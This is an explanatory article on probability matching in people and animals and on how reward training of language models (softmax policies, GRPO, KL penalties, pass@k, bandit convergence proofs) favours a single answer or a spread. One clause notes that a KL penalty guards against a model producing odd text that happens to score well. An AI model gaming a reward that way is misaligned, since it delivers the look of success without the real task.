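# Probability matching and randomness in reward-trained language models

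## Matching, maximizing and the language model as a policy

Probability matching means choosing each option in proportion to how often it turns out to be right. Psychologists have studied it in people and animals since the 1950s. It also bears on large language models, which pick words at random from a probability distribution that developers reshape with rewards. When those rewards depend partly on luck, training might push a model towards a single best answer or leave it spreading its answers over several, as people often do with their guesses.

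In a simple guessing task, the right answer on each round is A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%, regardless of earlier rounds. A player who maximizes always chooses the option with the highest expected reward, so they guess A every time and win 60% of the rounds. A player who matches guesses A on 60% of rounds and B on 40%, and wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. In general, if the better of two options is right with probability p, maximizing wins a fraction p of rounds and matching wins p² + (1 − p)², which is smaller whenever 1/2 < p < 1.

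### What people and animals do

Many people match even though maximizing earns more. In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (Koehler and James, 2009), 120 students guessed the colours of marbles drawn from a computerized bag. They learned that 40 random draws had produced, say, 30 green marbles and 10 red, and then guessed 20 more draws at $0.50 for each correct guess. Guessing green every time earns $7.50 on average, and matching earns $6.25. Of the 102 students whose data the researchers kept, 46 guessed in exact proportion to their own estimates of the mix, and only 14 maximized.

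One popular explanation is that people look for patterns in the sequence and switch between options to follow them. To test this, Koehler and James showed some students the draws one at a time and gave others only the totals, which leave no sequence to search. They also had some students guess marble by marble and others state how many of each colour they would guess. Neither change had a detectable effect on matching. Koehler and James prefer a simpler account, called expectation matching, in which people quickly form the expectation that about 15 of the next 20 marbles will be green and then use that expectation as their set of guesses. When the students later saw both strategies described, 18 of the 46 strict matchers ranked maximizing above matching. These students, at least, seem to have matched because maximizing hadn't come to mind.

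Some evidence still supports the pattern-search explanation. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, gave people repeated choices between shapes, one of which was rewarded 70% of the time. By the end, 5 of 20 participants were maximizing with two shapes, compared with 12 of 20 with three. The gap was similar when the task was twice as long (13 of 39 against 26 of 39). The researchers think patterns are harder to search for among three options, so people give up sooner and settle on the best one. Baboons maximized with both two and three shapes, but when a wrong choice only delayed the food, most of them stopped maximizing and kept touching the same part of the screen.

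The disagreement may come partly from differences between the tasks. The students in the marble study got no feedback while guessing, whereas the shape-choosers learned after every choice whether they had won. With feedback, ordinary learning habits can produce something close to matching without any intention to match. If A is right 60% of the time, a player who always repeats the last right answer will guess A 60% of the time, and a player who picks the most common of the last three right answers will guess A about 65% of the time. In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 adults. They estimated that 85% of the adults searched for patterns, but that this lowered their performance by only about 6%, compared with 19% for exploration (trying an option to learn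 more about it) and 13% for recency (giving too much weight to the latest outcomes). These estimates depend on the learning model being roughly right, and researchers don't agree on why people match.

Not knowing the odds can't fully explain matching either. In *Explaining Human Choices with Simple Vector Representations*, DiBerardino and Anderson (2025) showed people the probabilities on the screen during a game of hide-and-seek, and the seekers' choices still fitted a blend of matching and maximizing. In the 60/40 task, an even blend would mean guessing A 80% of the time. Matching and maximizing are therefore better thought of as two points on a scale than as two categories that every player must fit.

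### The matching law and Thompson sampling

The matching law sounds like the same thing and isn't. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein formulated it in 1961 from experiments with pigeons. It compares an animal's choices with the rewards the animal actually collects: if 70% of its choices go to one option, then 70% of its rewards come from that option. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, warn against confusing this with probability matching, and the guessing task bears them out. Over 100 rounds, a probability matcher guesses A 60 times and wins 36 of those, and guesses B 40 times and wins 16. So A receives 60% of the guesses but supplies 36/52, or 69%, of the winnings, which breaks the matching law. A player who always guesses A gives A all the guesses and gets all the winnings from it, which satisfies the law. (So does a player who always guesses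 B.)

Pigeons in a comparable situation mostly maximize. In *Maximizing and matching on concurrent ratio schedules*, Herrnstein and Loveland (1975) gave them two options, each of which produced a reward after a varying number of responses. When one option needed fewer responses on average, the birds usually settled on it exclusively.

The matching law constrains behavior more when rewards build up over time. In many animal experiments, a reward becomes available after a delay and then waits until the animal collects it, so even the poorer option is worth an occasional visit. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* notes that following the matching law is then optimal or nearly so. In *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, Guo and Hermundstad (2025) derived the conditions under which matching is optimal for an animal that samples each option at a fixed rate. The best policy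 often obeys the law when all options refill in the same way, but it can depart from the law when they refill in different ways.

In the 60/40 task nothing refills, and the chance that A is right doesn't depend on how often anyone has guessed it. Sakai and Fukai prove that a learner ends up obeying the matching law if it seeks the highest average reward but ignores the effect of its past choices on later payoffs. When past choices have no such effect, as in this task, a maximizer obeys the law too. So a proof that a learning method "leads to matching" in Herrnstein's sense is no reason to expect a 60/40 split.

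Computer scientists sometimes call Thompson sampling "probability matching." This method, from 1933, chooses among options with unknown payoffs by picking each option with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) explains that the name comes from this match between the chance of choosing an option and the chance that it is optimal. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) distinguishes this from the psychologists' usage, in which choices match the probability of an outcome.

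Thompson sampling and probability matching diverge quickly as data accumulates. Suppose a player starts by treating every possible success rate for A as equally likely. If three of the first five rounds come up A, the probability that A is the better option is about 66%. If 60 of the first 100 do, it is about 98%. A Thompson sampler guesses A at those rates, and eventually almost always, while a probability matcher keeps guessing A 60% of the time. The spread in Thompson sampling is a form of exploration, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, because it comes from uncertainty about which option is best and shrinks as that uncertainty does.

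### How a language model is a policy

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems with rewards, a policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model already is a policy. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary typically holds between 32,000 and 128,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum:

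P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If A and B were the only tokens, a gap of 0.41 would give a 60/40 split and a gap of 4.6 would give 99/1. No finite gap gives exactly 100%, so a softmax policy can get arbitrarily close to maximizing but never reach it.

To write an answer, the software draws one token at random from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Kernelized Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes this loop, which runs until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) states formally. For example, if an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.75, its probability is 0.6.

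Researchers can treat each token as an action, or treat the whole response as one action. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that under the second view, a task with a single exchange becomes a contextual bandit, with one situation (the prompt), one choice and one reward. This is the guessing task with a vast number of options instead of two. But many different responses can end in the same final answer, and the probability of answering A is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that end in A. A model can therefore vary its wording a great deal and still answer A every time.

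The spread also depends on the sampling temperature, which users can change. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. A policy that chooses A over B 60% of the time at temperature 1 chooses A 69% of the time at temperature 0.5, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, so any claim that a model matches or maximizes needs to specify the temperature.

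Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread across the options. It is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each option and ln is the natural logarithm. For two options it is 0.69 at 50/50, 0.67 at 60/40, 0.06 at 99/1 and zero when one option has all the probability. Saldana and colleagues also used entropy to measure how varied their participants' choices were.

### One step of reward training

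Reward training repeats four steps: sample, score, compare and update. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, the model first writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer then receives a reward (*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, 2026). The reward may come from a verifier, which is a program or model that checks the answer and usually returns 1 or 0, or from a reward model trained to predict human preferences.

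The comparison gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward the policy currently earns on that prompt. GRPO estimates that average from the group. Suppose a model gives eight answers in the guessing task, five of them A and three of them B, and A is right this time. The average reward is 5/8, so each A has an advantage of +0.375 and each B has −0.625. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, which turns these figures into about +0.77 and −1.29. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division because it biases the gradient estimate. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the gradient.

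The update then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, each in proportion to its advantage. GRPO is therefore a policy gradient method. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) also classifies two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, as policy gradient methods. They differ from GRPO mainly in how they estimate the advantage. PPO trains a separate network to predict the reward, and RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. GRPO and PPO also clip the update, which limits how much a single batch of answers can change a token's probability.

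Many training set-ups add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before reward training. The KL divergence, the quantity in the penalty, is

KL = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π(y) is the probability of answer y under the current policy and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model. Training then aims for a high expected reward minus β times this quantity, and developers choose the weight β. If the reference model splits its guesses 50/50, a 60/40 policy has a divergence of 0.02 and a 99/1 policy has 0.64. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the term as keeping the policy close to the reference model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the purpose as preventing degenerate solutions, such as odd text that happens to score well. The usual GRPO code adds the penalty directly to the training loss, according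 to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), whereas older methods subtract it from the reward.

### Randomness in the reward, in the policy and between runs

People who call a trained model "random" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

The reward can be random. A reward is noisy if the same answer to the same prompt can earn different amounts on different occasions. In the guessing task, answer A earns 1 on 60% of occasions and 0 on the rest. An AI judge that scores the same essay differently on two readings also makes the reward noisy. This randomness comes from the task or the grader, so it remains even if the model answers A every time.

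A policy is random if one trained model, given the same prompt at the same temperature, gives different answers when sampled repeatedly. This can happen without any noise in the reward. If a prompt asks for a prime number below ten, a verifier will give each of the four right answers a reward of 1 every time, and the model may still vary among them. A model can also talk about chance without having a random policy, for example by always replying "A, with 60% probability". Probability matching is a claim about the policy, so the direct test is to sample the same model many times.

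Finally, separate training runs can produce models with different policies, because each run samples different answers and may see the prompts in a different order. Suppose ten models are trained on the guessing task, and six end up always answering A while four always answer B. Their pooled answers split 60/40, which looks like matching, although no single model varies its answer. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* makes the corresponding distinction among mathematical models of learning. Some learning rules converge to a random limit, meaning that each run settles at a point that depends on chance. Others, which take steps of constant size, keep fluctuating within a stable distribution. Averaging over runs can hide this difference, so experimenters have to examine each model separately, much as Koehler and James scored each student.

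## Which training goals favour one answer and which favour a spread

A policy in the 60/40 guessing task is described by one number, the probability p of saying A. The best p depends on what the training counts as success. It is 1 when the goal is to maximise expected reward, but it can be 0.6 or close to 0.5 for similar-sounding goals.

### Expected reward

A guess of A wins 60% of the time and a guess of B wins 40%, so the expected reward is

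0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which is a straight line. Moving ten percentage points from B to A adds two points to the win rate, whether p starts at 0.1 or at 0.9. It never pays to stop partway, so the best policy is p = 1.

The same argument works for any number of answers. Expected reward is the sum of π(y) × r̄(y), where r̄(y) is the average reward of answer y. This is a weighted average of fixed numbers, so it can't exceed the largest of them. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves this for a model's choice of a single token. The goal is linear in the policy, so a deterministic policy (one that always makes the same choice) attains the maximum. The paper concludes that training without an added restraint inevitably produces deterministic policies, but its proof shows only that a deterministic policy is among the best ones, not that a training algorithm will reach one.

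Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that even in tasks with many steps, some deterministic policy is always optimal as long as the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation.

Noise in the reward changes which policy is best only if it changes the averages r̄(y). The expected reward would still be 0.4 + 0.2p if a grader gave exactly 0.6 for every A and 0.4 for every B, or if it gave B a reward of 10 on 4% of occasions and nothing on the others. Noise does make it harder to learn from a limited number of samples which answer is better. Errors that favour one answer shift the averages, and a large enough shift towards B would make B the better answer.

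*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that varied behaviour is a rational response to uncertainty about what the reward should be, and proposes training on a distribution of reward functions instead of one. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because if training averages the reward over that distribution, each answer again has one fixed average reward and the objective is still linear in the answer probabilities. A spread can be strictly better than any single answer only if the objective is nonlinear in those probabilities.

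### Imitating the observed answers

Language models first learn by imitation, in which training raises the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to existing text. In the guessing task, an imitation learner would see a record of right answers, 60% of them A, and adjust p to maximize the average log-probability of that record:

0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The curve peaks at p = 0.6, where its slope, 0.6/p − 0.4/(1 − p), is zero, so the best imitator is a probability matcher. The curve's height is −0.673 there, compared with −0.693 at p = 0.5 and −1.848 at p = 0.99. At p = 1 it falls to minus infinity, because the model gives zero probability to something that happens in 40% of rounds.

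This also holds for any number of answers. If answer y makes up a share q(y) of the data, then

Σ q(y) ln π(y) = Σ q(y) ln q(y) − Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/π(y)]

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is zero only when the policy equals the data. An imitator therefore matches whatever frequencies the data contain. If the data held people's guesses instead of the right answers, and those people always guessed A, imitation would lead to p = 1.

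Training on log-likelihood produces matching only when the same prompt has different right answers on different occasions, because raising the probability of one answer then lowers the probability of another. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares expected reward with log-likelihood on problems that each have one right answer. If p is the probability of giving that answer, both p and ln p are highest at p = 1. The logarithm here changes only how much each problem counts. Its slope is 1/p, so a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets 50 times the weight of one it solves half the time.

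### The Bush–Mosteller rule

Psychologists had a learning rule with the same outcome long before language models existed. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller developed it in the 1950s to describe learning in people and animals. After each round the learner sees the right answer and moves p a fixed fraction θ of the way towards it:

- if A was right, p becomes p + θ(1 − p)
- if B was right, p becomes p − θp

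Since A is right 60% of the time, the average change in p is

0.6θ(1 − p) − 0.4θp = θ(0.6 − p)

The expected change in p, the probability of choosing A, is positive when p is below 0.6 and negative when it is above, so the average p settles at 0.6, matching the chance that A is right. Estes and Suppes derive the equivalent recursion in *Foundations of Linear Models*, where the new average is (1 − θ) times the old one plus θ times the chance that A is right. With θ = 0.1, learners who start at p = 0.5 average about 0.565 after ten rounds.

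The average p settles, but an individual learner's p keeps moving because each new round pulls it towards 0 or 1. With θ = 0.1, its standard deviation ends up at about 0.11, so a learner that matches on average will often have a p as low as 0.5 or as high as 0.7.

If a softmax over two logits produces p, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap between the logits is 1 − p when A is right and −p when B is right. The Bush–Mosteller rule resembles imitation because it changes p in proportion to the same two quantities. When A is right 60% of the time, they average to zero at p = 0.6.

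A reward learner gets different feedback: it finds out how its own answer did, but nobody shows it the right one. Norman (1968), in *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers*, analysed a version of the rule for this situation. A reward makes the chosen answer more probable, and a failure leaves p unchanged. To move up, the learner now has to say A and be right, which happens with probability 0.6p. To move down, it has to say B and be right, which happens with probability 0.4(1 − p). The average change becomes

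0.6p × θ(1 − p) − 0.4(1 − p) × θp = 0.2θp(1 − p)

which is positive everywhere between 0 and 1. As the learner says B less often, it also collects fewer rewards for B, so the force that held p at 0.6 fades away. Norman proved that p ends at 0 or 1 with probability 1, and that the chance of ending on the worse answer is very small when θ is small.

Some of the animal experiments that Norman cites fit this contrast. When animals could go back after a wrong choice and find the reward on the other side, results varied with species and type of task, but animals that couldn't go back consistently came to choose the better option very often.

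With only two answers, a learner can infer from a failed B that A was right. A rule that moved p towards A after a failed B, as it does after a rewarded A, would return to probability matching. A language model usually has far more than two possible answers, so a reward of 0 rules out one answer without showing which is right.

### Several attempts at the same question

Developers often sample several answers to a prompt and count it as solved if at least one is right. The chance of this is called pass@k, where k is the number of samples. In the guessing task, let the model make k independent guesses about the same round. All of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k if the right answer is A, and p^k if it is B. So

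pass@k = 1 − 0.6(1 − p)^k − 0.4p^k

For k = 1 this is the straight line again, and p = 1 is best. For larger k it is a curve with a peak where the slope is zero, which means that 0.6(1 − p)^(k−1) = 0.4p^(k−1). Rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = 1.5^(1/(k−1))

| Guesses per round (k) | Best probability of saying A | Chance of at least one right guess | The same chance when always saying A |
|---|---|---|---|
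| 1 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% | 60% |
| 3 | 55.1% | 87.9% | 60% |
| 10 | 51.1% | 99.9% | 60% |

With two guesses, the best policy is exactly probability matching. With more guesses, the best policy moves towards an even split, because at least one guess will almost certainly be A and the remaining risk is that none is B. *RSPO* (2025) explains the general effect using the slope of pass@k with respect to w, the probability that a single answer is right. This slope is k(1 − w)^(k−1), which shrinks quickly as w grows. At w = 0.5 and k = 10, the chance that all ten answers are wrong is already below one in a thousand, so the model gains more by moving probability to cases where it still fails.

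The exact match at k = 2 depends on there being two answers. If three answers are right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the best policy for two guesses chooses them about 61%, 35% and 3% of the time, which favours the likelier answers more than matching does.

This goal is also linked to imitation. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that the gradient of the log-likelihood is the sum of the gradients of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, each divided by its k. In the guessing task at p = 0.6, the first term pushes p up, the second is zero, and the later terms together push it down by the same amount. Log-likelihood therefore leads to matching by balancing goals that favour a single answer against goals that favour a more even split.

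A spread has no advantage when the model can tell which answer is right. If A were right in every round, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is highest at p = 1 for every k. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) considers a model with limited accuracy across many problems. It assumes that the model's more confident answers are at least as likely to be right as its less confident ones, and proves that the best policy for N samples keeps its highest confidence below a limit that falls as N grows. For a single sample, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer most likely to be right. The experiments in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) fit this pattern, since models trained for k = 1, 4 or 8 did best when tested with the same number of samples or the closest to it.

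Whether the samples are independent also matters. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies a version of the goal in which the k answers may depend on one another. In the guessing task, a coordinated pair of one A and one B wins every round without randomness, compared with 76% for the best independent pair. When the answers must be sampled independently, random variation substitutes for this coordination.

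A similar problem arises when a player keeps guessing until one guess is right. In Eysenbach and Levine's example, a cookie is in one of two jars, and someone who looks only in the left jar may never find it. If the searcher can't remember where they have looked, the expected number of tries is the sum of q(y)/π(y), where q(y) is the chance that the cookie is in jar y and π(y) is the chance of opening that jar on each try. The best policy makes π(y) proportional to the square root of q(y). When the chances are 60% and 40%, a searcher following this policy opens the more likely jar 55.1% of the time and takes 1.98 tries on average. Matching and an even split both take exactly 2. *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) traces the square-root rule to earlier work by Sundaresan and notes that, surprisingly, matching isn't optimal. A searcher with a memory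 would open the more likely jar first and then the other, taking 1.4 tries on average.

### Opponents and situations that look alike

A random policy is also worthwhile against an opponent who can exploit predictability. In a simple example, a player guesses A with probability p and B otherwise, and an opponent who knows p, but not the next guess, decides which answer will be right. The opponent chooses B if p is above one half and A if it is below, so the player's chance of winning is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The player does best with p = 1/2, which guarantees a 50% win rate. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure.

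The best mix against an opponent depends on the stakes and need not match how often each answer has been right. If a correct A paid $2 and a correct B paid $1, the player should say A only a third of the time, which earns $0.67 on average whatever the opponent does. Mixing is best only if the opponent can change which answer is better. If they could set A's chance of being right only between 55% and 80%, A would always be the better answer and the player should say it every time.

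Eysenbach and Levine use this idea to explain maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which adds the policy's entropy to its expected reward. They show that this goal is equivalent to a game against an adversary who picks the reward function from a particular set. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that maximizing this kind of goal with a suitably altered reward raises a lower bound on how well the policy does in the worst case.

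Eysenbach and Levine also describe maximum entropy learning as probability matching, but they mean that the policy matches a distribution built from the exponential of the reward. In the guessing task, with reward and entropy weighted equally, this gives p = 0.55 instead of 0.6.

Memory limits can make randomness optimal even without an opponent. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, gave a small example that works like two identical-looking rooms. Action A is right in one room and B in the other. The right action earns a point and moves the agent to the other room, while the wrong action loses a point and leaves it where it is. An agent that always chooses A earns at most one point before getting stuck in the room where B is right, losing a point on every step.

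For an agent that chooses A with a fixed probability p, the long-run average payoff per step is −(1 − 2p)². This is −1 when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at zero when p = 1/2. The payoff is curved in p because the agent's actions affect which room it enters next. The more often it chooses A, the more time it spends in the room where A is wrong. If something outside the agent's control picked the room each time, and A were right 60% of the time, the payoff would be linear in p and always choosing A would again be best. So an agent's inability to tell two situations apart is not enough to justify a random policy.

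Here too, a policy with memory does better than a random one. Singh and colleagues point out that alternating between A and B loses at most one point and then wins on every step. A language model can alternate within a single text, where its earlier words are part of its input, but not across separate samples from the same prompt.

### Exact ties

If A and B were each right half the time, the expected reward would be 0.5 whether the model always said A, always said B or mixed the two in any proportion. The same applies when a prompt has several fully correct answers. If the prompt asks for a prime number below ten, a model that always says 7 gets the same reward as one that varies among all four. Maximising expected reward rules out wrong answers here, but it favours neither a single right answer nor a spread of them. The model's final behaviour then depends on its starting point and the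 details of the training.

When two answers are equally good for a single guess, allowing several guesses favours a spread in some cases but not others. If A and B are each right in half of the rounds, and never in the same round, a model with two guesses does best by splitting its probability evenly between them. If a verifier accepts both answers every time, the first guess already succeeds and variety adds nothing. A training goal favours a spread in that case only if it rewards variety directly. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) analyses a goal that adds a small bonus for differences between the sampled solutions. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policies with and without the bonus put all their probability on correct solutions, but those with the bonus cover more of them.

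Ties also have to be exact. If A is right 51% of the time and B 49%, the expected reward is 0.49 + 0.02p, and the best policy is again to say A every time. An imitator trained on the same rounds would say A 51% of the time, so a tiny difference in the odds barely changes how often it gives each answer.

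## What policy gradients do when rewards are random

Always saying A earns the most reward on average in the 60/40 guessing task. But a training algorithm learns only from individual wins and losses, so it might settle on the wrong answer or take very long to find the right one. Mathematicians study this in bandit problems, where a learner chooses repeatedly among fixed options, called arms, after slot machines. The guessing task has two arms, A and B, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

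### The gradient bandit algorithm

The simplest policy gradient method for this problem gives each arm its own logit. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, describe it as a loop:

1. Turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax and sample one arm.
2. Observe that arm's reward, R.
3. Raise the sampled arm's logit by η × (1 − its probability) × R.
4. Lower every other arm's logit by η × (that arm's own probability) × R.

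Here η is the step size, or learning rate. Suppose both logits start at 0, so each arm has a probability of 50%, and η is 0.1. If the learner samples A and wins, A's logit rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and B's falls by 0.05. The gap between them is now 0.1, which raises A's probability to 52.5%. If the learner instead samples B and wins, A's probability drops to 47.5%. A loss changes nothing because each change is multiplied by R, which is 0.

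From this starting point, A wins in 30% of rounds and B in 20%, so A gains ground on average. More generally, if p is the probability of A, a win for A widens the gap by 2η(1 − p) and a win for B narrows it by 2ηp. The average change in the gap is

0.6p × 2η(1 − p) − 0.4(1 − p) × 2ηp = 0.4ηp(1 − p)

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so nothing holds the policy at 60%.

The formula has the same shape as the one for Norman's rule, but Norman's rule changes the probability directly, whereas this algorithm changes the logits. Near 0% or 100%, a change in the logits barely affects the probability, so the average change in p is only about 0.4ηp²(1 − p)². This makes learning slow, but it also stops the learner from settling permanently on the wrong arm, as Norman's learner occasionally does.

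### Convergence to the best arm

Mei and colleagues proved that with a small enough constant step size, the probability of choosing the best arm approaches 1 almost surely, meaning with probability 1 over the randomness in the samples and rewards. They also proved an O(1/t) convergence rate, which means that after t steps the expected reward falls short of the best arm's by at most C/t, where the constant C depends on the problem and the starting point.

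Earlier proofs usually made the step size shrink over time, because a constant step size can leave a learner fluctuating forever, as it does under the Bush–Mosteller rule. Mei and colleagues showed that here the noise shrinks even when the step size is constant. When the learner chooses A 99% of the time, a win for A moves the logit gap by only 0.02η. A win for B still moves it by almost 2η, but the learner rarely samples B. Between p = 50% and p = 99%, the average progress per step falls by a factor of about 25, while the variance of the steps falls by a factor of about 31. The noise never overwhelms the progress, so the step size can stay constant.

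The proof also requires that the learner keep trying A even after a run of bad luck. Mei and colleagues showed that an arm's probability can't shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the learner never stops sampling any arm. If the policy were converging on B, its average reward would approach 0.4, but it would still try A occasionally, earning 0.6 on average and raising A's logit. In the long run this increase outweighs the noise, so B can't end up with all the probability.

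The theorem assumes that no two arms have the same average reward. The rate also requires a very small step size, about 0.00035 for the guessing task.

The convergence result is better established than the rate. The current version of the 2023 paper fixes a mistake in the convergence proof. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, reports that other researchers found a small issue in the argument about total lost reward, and that the corrected bound is probably slightly weaker. Lattimore's proof bounds the total lost reward when the step size is small compared with the square of the smallest gap in average reward, and it allows several arms to tie for best.

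*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the algorithm converges to the best arm almost surely with any constant step size, not just small ones, again assuming no ties. The key part of the proof shows that the learner can't sample only one arm forever. If it did, that arm's logit would rise only to a finite level, and the other arms' logits would fall only to a finite level. Every arm would then keep a probability above some fixed minimum, so the learner would eventually sample the others again.

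The paper's simulations show that a run guaranteed to converge eventually can still be far from the best reward after a million steps. They used four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with ten runs of a million steps for each setting. With step sizes of 1 and 10, all the runs converged quickly. With a step size of 100, one run was still far from the best reward at the end, and with 1,000, three were. These runs were stuck near policies that almost always chose a worse arm. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) similarly finds that any constant step size leads to the best arm in a continuous-time version of the problem, but its proof that total losses stay low requires a small step size.

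A policy can also converge to a single answer under a different update rule. In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026), a softmax policy learns by imitating its own samples, weighted by their rewards. The paper proves that this policy converges to the best arm if no other arm is equally good.

### How long convergence takes

Replacing each random update with its average gives a differential equation, an approach that *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems* (2020) also uses. For the guessing task, starting from 50%, the solution is

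η × steps = 5(z + sinh z), where z = ln [p/(1 − p)] and sinh z = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2

| Probability of saying A | Step size × steps | Steps needed if η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 82 |
| 90% | 33 | 660 |
| 99% | 270 | 5,400 |
| 99.9% | 2,530 | 50,600 |

The policy passes 60% early and then slows down. Late in training, cutting the share of B by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many steps, which is the O(1/t) rate again. With η = 0.05, the learner still says B nearly 120 times between steps 10,000 and 100,000, although its chance of saying B at each step is about half a percent or less. With the tiny step size in the 2023 theorem, reaching 60% would take about 11,600 steps and reaching 99% about 765,000.

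Finding a model at 60% is therefore weak evidence of probability matching, because a maximizing algorithm also passes through 60% on its way up. Testing the same model at several points in training helps, since a matcher would stay at 60% and a policy gradient learner would keep rising. Starting from 80% separates them even more clearly, because a matcher would fall towards 60% while the policy gradient learner would, on average, rise further.

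The time needed is inversely proportional to the gap between the average rewards. If the odds were 51/49 instead of 60/40, every stage would take ten times as long, and a run could easily end with the model still close to an even split.

Individual runs also scatter around the average path. With η = 0.1, the policy reaches 60% after about 41 steps on average, but a typical run at that point falls between 49% and 70%. With η = 0.01, it takes about 410 steps, and the typical range narrows to between 56% and 63%. Smaller steps average over more rewards to reach the same point, so chance affects each run less.

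A poor starting point adds a long delay because the learner rarely tries A. If A's probability starts at 1%, the step size multiplied by the number of steps must reach 270 before the averaged dynamics bring it to 50%. Mei and colleagues proved that such plateaus can occur. In their simulations with ten arms, where the best arm started at 2% or 3%, its probability stayed low for a long time before rising towards 1.

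### When updates commit to a wrong arm

Some faster algorithms can permanently stop sampling the best arm. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the committal rate to explain why. It measures how quickly an algorithm would commit to an arm if it sampled that arm in every round. If the combined probability of all the other arms would then shrink like 1/t^α, where t is the number of rounds, the committal rate for that arm is α. The paper proves that an algorithm can be certain to find the best arm only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse arm.

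The gradient bandit algorithm has a committal rate of exactly 1. Natural policy gradient is a variant that divides the reward by the sampled arm's probability, multiplies the result by η, and adds it to that arm's logit. Its committal rate is infinite. When the learner knows the exact average rewards, the natural version converges much faster than the plain one. When the natural version has to learn from its own samples, it has a positive probability of ending up on any arm, including the worst.

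For example, suppose A always gives a reward of 1, B always gives 0.5, both start with probability 50%, and η = 1. If the first ten samples are all B, A's probability drops to 9.4% under the plain algorithm and 0.27% under the natural version. As the run of Bs continues, A's probability under the plain algorithm falls roughly as 1/t, which is slow enough that the learner is certain to try A again eventually. Under the natural version, it falls by about 40% per step, so fast that about 24% of learners never try A.

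The same comparison explains the difference from Norman's rule. Under that rule, each reward for B multiplies the probability of A by a constant below 1, so A's probability shrinks exponentially and an unlucky learner may never return to A.

Speed and certainty conflict for a broad class of algorithms. Mei, Dai and colleagues proved that if an algorithm commits to some worse arm as readily as to the best one, it can't both find the best arm with certainty and have a chance of converging faster than O(1/t). The theorem also assumes that sampling the best arm never lowers the algorithm's probability of choosing it again. One remedy is to run a fast algorithm several times and keep the best result. The researchers note that PPO builds on natural policy gradient, and argue that this helps explain why results vary so much with the random seed. But their theorems assume that each arm gives the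 same reward every time, so only the sampling is random, and they therefore don't cover the 0.6 and 0.4 arms.

A low committal rate doesn't guarantee success either. An algorithm that never updates its policy has a rate of zero. So does natural policy gradient when the learner first subtracts an amount larger than the best arm's reward from every reward, because sampling an arm then always makes it less probable. The policy keeps shifting among the arms forever, so its answers stay varied, but their frequencies don't match any odds.

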